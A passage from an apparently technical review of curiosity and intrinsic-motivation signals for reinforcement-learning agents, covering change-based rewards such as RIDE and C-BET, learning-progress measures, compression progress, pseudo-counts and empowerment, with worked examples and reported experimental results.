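Merrick and Maher's game characters apply habituation to events, which are changes from one state to the next. If a character's sensors report its location and what it is carrying, picking up a key produces the event "one more key", wherever the character is. In *Modelling Motivation for Experience-Based Attention Focus in Reinforcement Learning*, Merrick (2007) uses events to represent tasks that bring about a change. In one test, a virtual sheep learned a routine for getting food from a machine and eating it.

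Comparing observations does not separate useful changes from random ones. Given the agent's beliefs about the three rooms, the chance that a lamp will differ between the next two visits is about 0.02 in the steady room, 0.33 in the new room and 0.5 in the coin room. An agent that maximised raw change would therefore keep returning to the coin room. Habituation solves this case because the coin room can produce only three events (the lamp turns on, turns off or stays the same), which soon become familiar. Like visit counts, habituation would fail if the lamp could show a million colours.

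### Changes the agent causes

Raileanu and Rocktäschel (2020), in *RIDE*, reward an agent for actions that alter its surroundings:

intrinsic reward = ‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

Here φ(s) and φ(s′) are the learned features of the states before and after the action, and N(s′) is the number of visits to the new state in the current episode. The agent learns the features as in the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, so they mainly describe things it can control. But RIDE compares the new state with the old one instead of with a prediction, so the agent gets a reward for opening a door even if it predicted the result perfectly.

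Dividing the reward by the square root of N, the number of times the agent has reached the state, discourages it from going back and forth. If two states are a distance of 1 apart, the first four arrivals at one of them give rewards of 1, 0.71, 0.58 and 0.5. In a 12-room maze, agents with this term visited about 100 different states per episode, while agents without it visited at most ten and ended up alternating between two.

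Raileanu and Rocktäschel tested RIDE in MiniGrid mazes that a program built afresh for each episode. It solved the hardest tasks, on which the other methods had found no reward after more than 100 million frames. In a seven-room maze, trained agents received these average intrinsic rewards:

| Method | Opening a door | Moving forward | Turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIDE | 0.0490 | 0.0181 | 0.0071 |
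| Random network distillation | 0.0032 | 0.0026 | 0.0031 |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | 0.0055 | 0.0056 | 0.0052 |

The methods use different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. RIDE rewarded opening a door almost seven times as much as turning, while the other two methods rewarded all three actions about equally.

RIDE's advantage was largest in mazes that changed every episode. When agents explored ten-room mazes of this kind without any task reward, those using RIDE reached every room. Agents using visit counts got only as far as the fourth room, those using random network distillation the third, and those using the Intrinsic Curiosity Module the second. When the maze stayed the same in every episode, agents using these three methods reached the ninth, ninth and sixth rooms, respectively.

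RIDE also handled a version of the noisy TV, a ball that changed to a random colour whenever the agent chose a particular action. Raileanu and Rocktäschel argue that the features leave out anything the agent cannot influence, but that doesn't fully explain this result, because the agent's own action triggers the colour change. The visit count may have helped too. MiniGrid has only six colours, so an agent that stood watching the ball would soon have seen every version of the scene. With a screen that could show millions of images, the count would stay at 1.

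Large changes can also be harmful. In another test, the agent had to avoid moving obstacles, even though chasing them would have earned it large intrinsic rewards. It learned to avoid them, but it lost a point for each collision, which also ended the episode. An agent exploring without a task would have no such penalty to learn from.

### Rare changes

Opening a door changes the scene as much the hundredth time as the first. Parisi, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *Interesting Object, Curious Agent*, therefore reward changes for being rare instead of large. Their method, C-BET, uses the reward

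intrinsic reward = 1/(N(s′) + N(c))

where N(s′) counts visits to the new state and N(c) counts how often the agent has observed the change c. Suppose the agent has reached two states ten times each, one by taking a step and the other by opening a door. If it has observed the step's change 990 times and the door's change 10 times, the step earns 0.001 and the door earns 0.05. Bumping into a wall produces "no change", which soon has a high count of its own, so pointless actions earn little.

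Turning on the spot changes what the agent sees without changing the world. To avoid rewarding such turns, Parisi and colleagues compute the change from a panorama that joins four views in fixed compass directions. The panorama is the same whichever way the agent faces.

The reward would eventually vanish as the counts grew, so at each step the agent resets them with a probability of at most 1 − γ, or at most once in 100 steps on average when γ is 0.99. Resetting them at the start of every episode would leave some places unvisited. Suppose the agent can go either to a pair of connected rooms or to a dead end. With fresh counts, alternating between the two rooms always earns more than staying in the dead end, so the agent would never go there. With random resets, it sometimes starts an episode with high counts for the pair and tries the dead end.

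C-BET agents first learn to explore without a task. In a new environment, the agent keeps this exploration policy fixed and adds its preferences to those of a second policy, which learns from task rewards. Parisi and colleagues trained agents in three MiniGrid environments and tested them in ten, seven of them new. Before learning from any task reward, C-BET's agents sometimes reached the goal in each of the ten. C-BET was the only method to solve a maze with locked doors, keys hidden in boxes and balls blocking the way. No method learned the largest 12-room maze. In realistic 3D apartments, C-BET's agents visited more than twice as many places in unfamiliar scenes as agents using the other methods.

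RIDE did little better than random behaviour in the MiniGrid transfer tests. Parisi and colleagues suggest that the methods with predictive models learned to predict these simple worlds before their policies had time to explore. This could explain the results for prediction-error rewards, but RIDE's reward doesn't disappear when predictions become accurate. RIDE had also explored new mazes well without task rewards in Raileanu and Rocktäschel's tests. The results may differ because Parisi and colleagues trained one policy on several kinds of environment, which Raileanu and Rocktäschel had not tried.

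C-BET has no special protection against flicker. A display that never repeats makes both the state and the change new, so the agent gets the highest possible reward for watching it. Grouping similar images before counting them can reduce this problem. Parisi and colleagues warn that an agent may learn to seek out objects that are dangerous in a later task.

### Predicting which actions change the screen

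An agent can also use change to decide which actions are worth trying. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, in which players press keys or click on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Many clicks do nothing. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that StochasticGoose, the winner of a competition held that summer, explored by predicting which actions would change the screen.

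Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* describes the method:

1. The agent records each action and whether the screen changed.
2. It trains a neural network to predict the probability of a change for every key and every cell it could click.
3. It picks actions at random, favouring those with a high predicted probability.
4. It clears its records and restarts the network at each new level, where different actions may matter.

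StochasticGoose scored 12.58% and completed 18 levels, using 255,964 actions. In one game it made nearly 350 clicks without effect before it learned where to click. The runner-up completed 13 levels by building a map of the game's states and discarding actions that changed nothing or led in a loop.

ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games were too easy to solve by random search. The full benchmark, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), penalises wasted actions, so an agent that needs ten times as many actions as a person to complete a level scores only 1% for it. Leading general models scored below 1% in March 2026 but have since done far better.

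An agent that favours any change may keep pressing a switch that only turns something on and off. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) presents an ARC-AGI-3 agent that stops a planned sequence when it returns to a state it has already visited, or when a repeated action changes no pixels. The check for repeated states flagged 2,331 of 9,913 analysed actions, but it also blocked six winning moves. Another 2026 entry, described by ARC Prize, stops clicking on a type of object for the rest of the level if clicking on it never changes anything.

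### Detecting that the rules have changed

So far, each lamp in the three rooms has had a fixed chance of being lit. Suppose instead that before each visit there is a probability of 0.01 that a room's chance is replaced by a new one, with every value equally likely. On visit 99, the steady room's lamp is dark for the first time. If the room has just changed, the agent should return to its original belief, which gives a dark lamp a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.01, a Bayes factor of 50. To find the probability of a change, the agent also needs to take into account how rare changes are. Assuming that the first 98 visits involved no change, Bayes' rule gives

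(0.01 × 0.5)/(0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

The agent should therefore still think the room has probably not changed. A second dark lamp would raise the probability of a change to about 0.95, and a lit one would lower it to about 0.15. The next visit would provide about 0.39 bits of information about whether the room had changed. A first visit to the new room would provide 0.28 bits, so the dark lamp has made the most familiar room the best one to explore.

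Changes are harder to detect in a noisy room. If the coin room's lamp became permanently lit, the first visit after the change would give a Bayes factor of 1, and the agent would have to find the lamp lit on ten visits in a row to get stronger evidence than a single dark lamp gives in the steady room. The probability the agent assigns to a change also depends on how often it expects changes. If it expected one with probability 0.001 per visit instead of 0.01, the dark lamp in the steady room would raise the probability of a change to only about 0.05.

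### A robot that returns to what has changed

*Curiosity driven exploration of sensory-motor mappings* (Karaoguz, Potapova and colleagues, 2011) describes a robot that responds to changed rules without calculating their probability. The robot points a laser at a board and learns where the spot will appear in its camera image. It stores examples that link laser positions to image positions, and predicts each new result from the nearest example. If the prediction is too far off, it stores the new result as another example. It deletes examples that have not produced a successful prediction for more than 80 steps.

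The robot chooses where to point next from a bell curve centred on the average horizontal position of its three newest examples. The width of the curve determines how narrowly it focuses:

σ = σ₀ + k_b t_b + k_f (t_f − s)²

The first term, σ₀, is a minimum width of 0.03, where 1 is the laser's full horizontal range. In the second term, which is for boredom, t_b is the number of steps since the robot last stored an example, and k_b is 0.05. In the third, which is for failure, s is the recent success rate in that region, the threshold t_f is 0.4, and k_f is 8. The failure term is zero when s is above t_f, and the total width cannot exceed 1.

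| Situation | Steps since last new example | Success rate | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar region has just changed | 0 | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| The robot has relearned the region | 10 | 0.9 | 0.53 |
| The region is too noisy to learn | 0 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

When a familiar region changes, the robot's predictions fail and it stores new examples there, which moves the centre of the curve to that region. Past successes there keep the curve narrow at first. If the new rule is learnable, the new examples soon produce successful predictions. If the results are random, the predictions keep failing and the curve widens. Ten failures in a row would reduce a success rate of 0.9 to about 0.1.

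To test the method, Karaoguz and colleagues placed a slanted board on the right side of the scene after 200 steps and removed it after 600. The robot then took up to 60% of its samples from the right-hand third after the first change and up to 80% after the second. An older method, which sampled wherever the robot had the fewest examples, took less than 20% and then about 10% from there, because the new examples from the right meant that the left had comparatively few. The experiment did not establish that the robot relearned faster, and it included no unlearnable region to test the failure term.

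Karaoguz and colleagues considered sending the robot wherever its errors were falling fastest, but errors first rise steeply after a change, so this signal would have sent the robot away from the region it needed to relearn. Monitoring errors can still help an agent adapt. Merrick changed a simulated game world after 50,000 steps and found that agents adapted faster if their motivation included competence, which rises as learning errors fall, than if interesting events alone motivated them.

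## How do agents measure complexity and learning progress?

Berlyne's measure of complexity depends partly on the viewer, because a stimulus is less complex when the viewer groups its elements into units. A page of print is a jumble of marks to a child who cannot read. As the child learns to group the marks into letters and then words, the page becomes less complex.

This measure is flawed as a curiosity signal because television static always counts as very complex. Static has thousands of dots and no pattern that would let a viewer group them. The models in Wu's complexity category therefore measure complexity relative to a learner, mostly by tracking learning progress, which is how much the learner's predictions improve.

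### The fall in error after one update

In the method that Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, as Oudeyer and Kaplan describe it, the agent does the following:

1. It makes a prediction, observes the outcome and measures its error, E.
2. It updates its world model on that observation.
3. It predicts the same observation again and measures the new error, E′.

learning progress = E − E′

In the three rooms with lamps, the agent can use surprisal as the error. Its learning progress is then the gain in the log-probability of what it saw. If the lamp is lit on the next visit, the results are:

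| Room | Prediction before | Prediction after | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady room | 99/100 | 100/101 | 0.0001 bits |
| Coin room | 50/100 | 51/101 | 0.014 bits |
| New room | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.415 bits |

The new room gives about 30 times as much reward as the coin room. But the coin room still gives more than it should, because the agent tests its updated model on the observation it has just learned from. If the lamp behaves like a fair coin, the update makes the agent's predictions for future visits slightly worse.

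This bias does little harm in the three rooms, where each visit changes the prediction less than the one before. It matters more for a model that keeps learning at a constant rate. For example, if each update moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards what the agent saw, the error on that observation always falls by a tenth, even if the observation was pure noise. Learning progress is then just the prediction error divided by ten, so the noisy TV problem returns. A neural network's updates are less regular, but they can also reduce the error on noise the network has just seen.

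*Curiosity-Critic*, by Vin Bhaskara and Haicheng Wang, tested one-step progress in the grid world where half the cells show random pixels. Late in training, the agent spent 32% of its time in the learnable half, while an agent that moved at random spent 43% there. Its world model also had a higher average error in that half, 2.94 compared with 2.35 for random movement. An agent rewarded for raw error did far worse, at 7.11. Bhaskara and Wang blame the one-step agent's results on the unreliability of measuring progress from a single observation, but the bias towards noise may also have contributed.

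### Comparing errors in similar situations

An agent can get a steadier measurement of its learning progress by comparing its current average error with an earlier average. The simplest method compares successive periods, whatever the agent was doing in each. Oudeyer and Kaplan call this "nonsense" and give the example of a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then looks at a white wall. Its error drops sharply, so it receives a large reward, although it has learned nothing about the leaf or the wall.

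Moving back to the leaf would raise the error again. If the robot counts this increase as a negative reward, it has an incentive to stay at the wall. If it treats negative rewards as zero, it can earn rewards forever by alternating between the leaf and the wall.

Wu attributes this flaw to Schmidhuber's method, but Oudeyer and Kaplan's formula for that method avoids it by comparing two predictions of the same observation. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) attribute the flaw to several other systems, including one that Kaplan and Oudeyer had built. That system worked for a robot with only one activity, moving its head and predicting where bright points would appear. With the same system, a robot that switched between gripping objects and tracking moving ones would compare errors from unrelated tasks.

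Their solution is to group similar situations into regions and measure progress separately in each:

progress in a region = average error there some time ago − average error there now

Each average covers a fixed number of recent predictions in the region. The robot adjusts the number and boundaries of the regions as it gains experience. If a region is too broad, it may include both the leaf and the wall, and the original problem returns. If a region is too narrow, it contains too few predictions for the robot to measure progress.

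The robot may need many predictions to measure its progress, because progress is a small difference between two noisy averages. Suppose the average error in a region has fallen by 0.01, while individual errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between two averages of n errors each has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √(2/n), which is larger than the progress until n reaches 5,000. With fewer predictions, the robot will often detect progress where there is none or miss progress it has made.

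### The playground experiment

Oudeyer and colleagues wanted robots to develop in stages, as infants do when they learn to roll over, then crawl and sit, then stand. Engineers often design such a sequence by hand, giving a robot easier versions of a task before harder ones. Each task takes a lot of work to break down this way, and a version that seems easy to a person may be hard for the robot's learning algorithm.

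Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity steers a robot towards the situations where it is making the most learning progress. The method was tested first on a simple simulated robot and then on a physical robot, which was placed on a baby's play mat with several objects and had to discover what it could do with each one.

The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, gradually moved on to harder ones and avoided those where it could learn nothing. In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues emphasise that nobody designed this sequence by hand. According to the 2007 paper, earlier systems of this kind had not been shown to go through more than one stage unless a person intervened or changed the surroundings.

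A simple calculation shows why stages appear. Suppose a robot can practise three activities, each of which starts with an error of 1:

| Activity | Error after n attempts | Initial progress per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | e^(−n/10) | 0.1 |
| Hard | e^(−n/100) | 0.01 |
| Impossible | 1 | 0 |

The robot starts with the easy activity. After about 23 attempts, its error has fallen to 0.1 and its progress has slowed to 0.01 per attempt, the same rate of progress as on the hard activity. From then on, it makes ten attempts at the hard activity for every one at the easy activity, which keeps the two rates equal. It never chooses the impossible activity.

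This assumes that the robot already knows how much progress it would make at each activity. A real robot has to try all three to find out, and occasionally return to the ones it stopped practicing in case they have become learnable.

### Compression progress

In 2006, Schmidhuber extended the idea from prediction to data compression. The agent stores its history of observations in as few bits as it can, and earns a reward when it finds a way to store the same history in fewer:

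compression progress = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Take three strings of 32 binary digits. Suppose the agent's compressor already knows how to shorten a run of identical digits, and learns to do the same for digits that alternate. If each of these descriptions takes 10 bits, the results are:

| String | Bits before | Bits after | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
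| 0000…, all zeros | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 0101…, alternating | 32 | 10 | 22 |
| 32 coin tosses | 32 | 32 | 0 |

Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for compressibility it has only just discovered. Wu says the agent looks for highly compressible data, but that description is too broad, because the first string is as compressible as the second and gives no reward. Schmidhuber used the same idea to explain beauty. As Wu puts it, beautiful data are simple, but the observer has not yet fully absorbed them.

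Compression and prediction are closely related. An agent that gives an outcome a probability q can store it in about −log₂ q bits, so the gain in log-probability on one observation is also the number of bits saved on it. Compression progress, however, covers the whole history, which reduces the bias towards noise. In the coin room, another lit lamp saves 0.014 bits on that visit but adds about 0.007 bits to the total needed to store the 98 earlier visits, leaving a net saving of only about 0.007 bits. But the agent has to re-examine its entire past after every update.

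### How well a representation separates classes

Wu's complexity category also includes a method by Pang and colleagues for programs that learn to sort examples into classes. Their program uses linear discriminant analysis, which combines the features of each example into a smaller set of numbers that separate the classes as well as possible. It measures curiosity as

curiosity = separation using the original features − separation using the combined features

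A large difference means the combined features are missing something that would help tell the classes apart. The program looks for examples where the difference is large, and Wu reports that this lets it improve with fewer examples.

This measures what the program has yet to learn and does not require any past improvement. It should also be low for noise, because classes that overlap completely cannot be separated with either set of features. However, it only works when the examples have class labels, which an exploring agent usually lacks.

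### Comparing a model with its past self

For large neural networks, the main practical problem is choosing what to compare the current model with. One approach, δ-Progress, keeps a copy of the model from δ updates ago and rewards the agent where the new model predicts better than the old one. If δ is small, the two models are nearly identical and the difference is hard to detect, but a large δ requires storing many copies, because each will later serve as the old model.

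Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, replaced the stored copies with a single blended model. After each update, the agent adjusts every weight of this old model slightly towards the new one:

old weights ← γ × old weights + (1 − γ) × new weights

The γ-Progress reward is the old model's error minus the new model's error. (This γ is separate from the discount factor.) In the experiments, γ was 0.9995, so a past model's influence halved about every 1,400 updates. The agent can therefore look far back while storing only two models. With δ-Progress, going back more than three updates proved impractical.

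They tested the method in a virtual room divided into four quadrants. The agent stood in the middle and could only turn, so it had to choose what to watch. The quadrants contained coloured balls, and the agent learned to predict their movements. In the mixed version, one quadrant contained a motionless ball, another a ball moving back and forth, and a third a ball moving at random. The fourth showed "animate" behaviour, such as one ball chasing another or a ball that hid when the agent looked at it. In the noisy version, three quadrants contained random movement.

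The researchers scored each agent by the inverse of its final prediction error, relative to an agent that looked around at random. They ran tests with eight animate behaviours, counting how often each agent became fixated on noise:

| Reward | Score in the mixed room | Score in the noisy room | Fixated on noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ-Progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| δ-Progress, one update back | 2.2 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
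| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

Agents using γ-Progress typically watched the animate balls early on and lost interest once they could predict them. Agents using δ-Progress avoided noise but showed no clear preference in seven of the eight tests, because their old and new models were too similar.

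Disagreement did worse in Kim and colleagues' tests than in Pathak and colleagues' tests, where it faded on noise. Kim and colleagues observed that their three models never settled on the same average prediction for random movement. A larger ensemble might have done better, but they lacked the resources to run one.

The size of γ-Progress's advantage is uncertain because the reported error bars come from the best five of ten runs, which hides failures. The agents also had an easier problem than a real robot would, since the researchers gave them the exact positions of visible objects and gave the world model information about which balls influenced each other.

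### Predicting the old model's error

Hou and colleagues avoid storing an old model altogether. Their method, Learning Progress Monitoring, trains a second network to predict how large an error the previous version of the world model would have made:

reward = predicted log error of the previous model − log error of the present model

The logarithm makes the reward depend on relative improvement. Halving an error gives the same reward whether the error falls from 10 to 5 or from 0.1 to 0.05.

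The agent updates both networks at fixed intervals and calculates the reward for each observation before training on it. This avoids the bias in the one-step method. On pure noise, the reward varies between observations, but it should average about zero once the error network is accurate. In the test with handwritten digits, the reward for both the predictable and the random images fell to zero after about 150 training steps, far sooner than with the method that subtracts estimated noise.

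Hou and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, their reward is at least a fixed multiple of information gain and is zero exactly when information gain is zero. The proof doesn't establish their conclusion that the reward rises and falls with information gain, because it sets only a minimum for the reward. An observation with little information could still produce a large reward.

The agent explored a 3D maze with 2,176 possible states, using images of 160 × 120 pixels. When one wall showed random pixels, it visited 1,434 states on average, more than with any other method. It also visited the most states, 1,340, when standing still replaced its view with a random photograph. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from remembered states reached slightly more states, 1,276 compared with about 1,269.

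The difference was larger in MountainCar, where the agents tried to cover as many combinations of position and speed as possible:

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |

Learning progress had the smallest drop in performance when noise was added, but it performed well below disagreement when there was no noise. One explanation is that an agent quickly learns a simple, deterministic world, so learning progress runs out before the agent has visited all of it.

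In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent began to score within 20 million steps, whereas random network distillation took about 50 million. The agent's intrinsic reward had been fading, but it jumped when the agent entered a new area, because the world model had something to learn again.

### Predicting the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang instead aim to reward each step for how much it improves predictions of everything the agent has seen so far. Recalculating every past error after every step would be very slow, requiring more than 600 million predictions over the 35,000 steps of their experiment.

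They get round this by adding up the improvements for one observation at a time. Suppose the agent's error on an observation is 10 when it first makes it, then 8, 5 and 2 after later updates. The improvements are 2, 3 and 3, which add up to 8, the first error minus the last. The intermediate errors cancel, so the agent needs only two numbers:

reward = present error − error that will remain after training

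The remaining error can't be measured yet, so the agent trains a small network, the critic, to estimate it. After each update of the world model, the critic learns to predict the updated model's error on the same observation. Setting the remaining error to zero would give Schmidhuber's prediction-error reward, while setting it to the error after one update would give his one-step progress.

Five runs in the grid world gave these average errors in the learnable half:

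| Reward | Final error | Late training time in the learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Known remaining error | 1.74 | 95% |
| Critic | 1.86 | 71% |
| Random network distillation on positions | 2.22 | 53% |
| No reward, random movement | 2.35 | 43% |
| One-step progress | 2.94 | 32% |
| Visit counts | 5.59 | 59% |

The critic's agent also learned faster, with its average error falling below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 34,400 for one-step progress. Random movement was hard to beat because the grid has no walls, so an agent can easily wander into the learnable half. Bhaskara and Wang have not tested the critic in environments with images or complex movement.

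The critic's estimates for the random cells came within 5% of the true value after only 400 steps. These cells are easier to estimate because an untrained model's error is about 7 everywhere, and in the random cells it stays there. It is harder for the critic to recognise that the error in the other cells will eventually fall.

The experiment also set all negative rewards to zero, which could cause problems in noisier settings. If a reward from noise is equally likely to be +1 or −1, it averages zero, but it averages 0.5 once the negative values are set to zero.

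### Slow starts, forgetting and moving targets

A learner often makes no visible progress at first, even on something it could eventually master. A fourth room might have a lamp that follows a fixed cycle of eight visits and is lit on four of them. If an agent needs two full cycles to recognise the pattern, its surprisal stays near 1 bit for the first 16 visits, as in the coin room. An agent that gives up after ten visits because it has made no progress will never discover the pattern.

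Kim and colleagues warn that δ-Progress can lead an agent to abandon hard material too soon if it compares models only a few updates apart. Their longer memory helps when progress is slow, but it can't detect progress before learning starts. Similarly, if one update barely reduces the error, the critic learns to treat nearly all of that error as permanent. In the grid world, neighbouring cells had related patterns, so learning about one cell helped the agent predict others. In environments without such patterns, the agent may need some random exploration or a novelty bonus to keep it trying until learning starts.

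Forgetting causes the opposite problem, where the agent appears to make progress but ends up no further ahead. Suppose its error in a room falls from 10 to 2, rises back to 10 while it trains elsewhere, and then falls to 2 again. By Bhaskara and Wang's formula, with a remaining error of 2, each visit that starts with an error of 10 earns a reward of 8. The agent earns 16, whereas an agent that remembered the room would earn 8 for the first visit and nothing for the second. Although the formula bases the reward on improvement over the whole history, it still rewards the agent again for relearning what it has forgotten.

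As Karaoguz and colleagues noted, learning progress can also steer an agent away from a place that has just changed. *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019) found that rewards requiring improvement can worsen behaviour when the agent has to track moving targets. It suggests rewarding the amount of learning instead, for example by taking the absolute value of the change in error. The steady room would then attract the agent if its lamp began to fail. But this formula would also reward the agent when its predictions get worse for no good reason, so the paper advises using it with care.

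## Where do the categories overlap, and what do they leave out?

Several curiosity signals fit more than one category. Learning progress is the clearest case, because it measures the learner more than the stimulus. Wu places it under complexity, Aubret and colleagues under surprise, and Oudeyer and Kaplan among measures of knowledge. The robotics review *Intrinsic motivation learning for real robot applications* places it under competence.

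### Borderline cases

Barto and colleagues call an observation novel if nothing in memory is close enough to it, and surprising if it violates a prediction. A locked car is familiar, but it surprises you if you have just pressed the unlock button. *Novelty is not surprise*, which models how people explore, makes a similar distinction. In its model, surprise depends on the previous state and the action taken, while novelty depends only on how rarely the new state has occurred.

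Random network distillation counts as a novelty measure by both tests. Although it uses prediction error, its predictor is matching a fixed encoding of the current frame. If a familiar door suddenly leads to the wrong familiar room, a world model makes a large error, while the distillation error stays small. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) complicates this classification by equating the method with two ways of measuring uncertainty.

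Barto and colleagues also object to treating improbable events as novel. A memorable event that has happened only once is unlikely to recur, but it would not be new if it did. Pseudo-counts avoid part of this problem because they depend on how much a probability rises, not on how low it is. But an event with a count of 1 still gets a large bonus. Macedo and Cardoso instead measure novelty as the distance to the most similar object in memory, so an exact repeat would have a novelty of zero.

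Information gain can be classified under surprise or uncertainty. Wu puts it under surprise, but Sun and colleagues place VIME, which rewards it, under uncertainty. Both choices make sense, because an agent can calculate the gain from an observation it has made, as a reaction to that event, or the gain it expects from the next one, which depends on what it has left to learn.

Information gain differs from surprisal even when both are calculated after the observation. Barto and colleagues describe an observer with two models of the world, both of which make an observation improbable. If both models give it a probability of 0.001, its surprisal is about 10 bits. The information gain is zero, because the observation does not help the observer choose between the models.

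Oudeyer and Kaplan define information gain differently, as the fall in the entropy of the agent's predictions. Seeing the lamp dark in the steady room would raise that entropy from 0.08 to 0.14 bits, so their formula would give the agent a reward of −0.06 for discovering that it had been overconfident.

Change overlaps with surprise. Wu notes that a change detector is a predictor that always expects the next observation to match the present one. In the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, replacing the forward model's prediction φ̂(s′) with the present features φ(s) turns the reward into

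(η/2) × ‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖²

Apart from the constant, this is the square of the distance that RIDE rewards. Unlike a world model, a predictor that always predicts no change never learns, so its errors don't fade. This is why RIDE also needs a visit count. Wu makes the remark about Karaoguz and colleagues' robot, but it fits that robot less well, because the robot predicts from stored examples and learns the new rule after a change.

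### Pseudo-counts and information gain

Bellemare and colleagues argue that counting visits and seeking information are "two sides of the same coin". Their proof uses the prediction gain, the rise in the log-probability of an observation after the density model learns from it:

prediction gain = ln ρ′ − ln ρ

If N is the pseudo-count, then

information gain ≤ prediction gain ≤ 1/N

and the prediction gain is also at most 1/√N. The main inequalities follow in three steps:

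1. The density model is a weighted mixture of simpler models. When the agent observes x, Bayes' rule gives more weight to the models that made x probable. The information gain is the average of ln[ρᵢ(x)/ρ(x)] under the new weights, where ρᵢ(x) is the probability that model i gave to x.
2. An average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average. If no model lowers its probability for x after seeing x, the average of ρᵢ(x) under the new weights is at most ρ′. The information gain is therefore at most ln ρ′ − ln ρ.
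3. The pseudo-count ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ) is at most ρ/(ρ′ − ρ), which equals 1/(e^PG − 1), where PG is the prediction gain. Since e^PG − 1 is at least PG, N is at most 1/PG, and so PG is at most 1/N.

If the lamp in each room is lit on the next visit, the values are as follows, using natural logarithms:

| Room | Pseudo-count of "lit" | Information gain | Prediction gain | 1/N | 1/√N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
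| New room | 1 | 0.193 | 0.288 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin room | 50 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Steady room | 99 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

The inequalities hold in every row, but they only set upper limits. A high pseudo-count guarantees that an observation gives little information, but an observation with a low pseudo-count may also give little. A lit lamp gives about 100 times as much information in the coin room as in the steady room, yet the 1/√N bonus is only 1.4 times as large.

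The theorem also concerns a density model, which describes how often observations occur, not a world model. An agent could know exactly how often it has seen a control panel without knowing what any of its buttons do. The proof therefore doesn't show that pseudo-counts approximate VIME's reward, which measures how much the agent learns about the effects of its actions.

Bellemare and colleagues use the theorem to argue that pseudo-counts are better than information gain. Information gain never exceeds 1/N, so by Kolter and Ng's result a bonus proportional to it shrinks too fast to guarantee near-optimal behaviour. This is a worst-case result about earning task rewards, so an agent meant to learn about its world may still do better with information gain.

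### Conflict and incongruity

Wu's table may lack a row for conflict because uncertainty already covers part of it. Entropy reflects how evenly matched the competing responses are, though not how strong or incompatible they are. Wu's design for a curious agent does include conflict, which it detects when a stimulus triggers several decisions at once.

Incongruity is easier to classify because Barto and colleagues treat it as surprise within a single stimulus. An agent could measure it as the surprisal of one part of an image given the rest, such as the surprisal of a second head given the body below it.

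An older method, Teuvo Kohonen's "novelty filter", stores past observations as lists of numbers. It finds the combination of those lists closest to a new observation and keeps the remainder. If memory holds (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), the closest combination to (2, 3, 1) is (2, 3, 0), and the remainder is (0, 0, 1). Barto and colleagues point out that this remainder is roughly the part of the observation that the other parts don't predict, so it would measure incongruity as well as novelty.

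Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a signal that also compares things present at the same time but rewards them for matching. For two sensor channels X and Y, they start from a distance

d = [H(X|Y) + H(Y|X)] / H(X, Y)

where H(X|Y) is the entropy left in X once the agent knows Y, and H(X, Y) is the entropy of the pair. Two independent fair coins have a distance of 1. If the coins agree 90% of the time, the distance falls to about 0.64. The synchronicity of the channels is C/d, where C is a constant, and the reward adds this up over all pairs of channels. A robot might earn it by clapping, which links what it sees, hears and feels. The formula breaks down when two channels match perfectly, because d is then zero.

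### Competence, control and skills

The collative variables describe what an agent observes, so they are a poor measure of what it can do. For example, a person may be able to predict where a juggler's balls will land without being able to juggle.

Competence models reward an agent for its performance on goals it sets itself. In Oudeyer and Kaplan's version, the agent chooses a goal g, tries to reach it and measures how far it missed:

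miss(g) = ‖result − g‖

One possible reward is the miss itself, which sends the agent to its hardest goals. The alternative is competence progress:

reward = miss on an earlier attempt − miss on the latest attempt

If a robot reaching for a cup misses by 20 cm and later by 5 cm, its competence progress is 15 cm. If it tries to touch the ceiling and always falls 50 cm short, its progress is zero. Rewarding the size of the miss would keep the robot reaching for the ceiling, much as rewarding prediction error keeps an agent watching a noisy television. Results vary between attempts, so Oudeyer and Kaplan suggest comparing averages over several attempts.

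Empowerment measures how much control an agent has over what it will observe:

empowerment = max I(next n actions; observation after them)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits of information the actions provide about the later observation, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about. Empowerment is 3 bits in a hall that leads to eight different rooms and zero in a cell with no way out. The agent cannot influence the lamps in the three rooms, so they add nothing to its empowerment.

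Oudeyer and Kaplan count empowerment as a knowledge-based signal, although it measures control. Unlike most curiosity signals, empowerment does not fade with experience. The hall is still worth 3 bits on the thousandth visit, so the agent has a reason to stay there. Aubret and colleagues left empowerment out of their 2023 survey because they knew of no case where it had been used successfully for exploration in complex environments.

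Skill discovery trains an agent to behave in several distinguishable ways. It maximises the mutual information between a skill g and the states s that the skill leads to:

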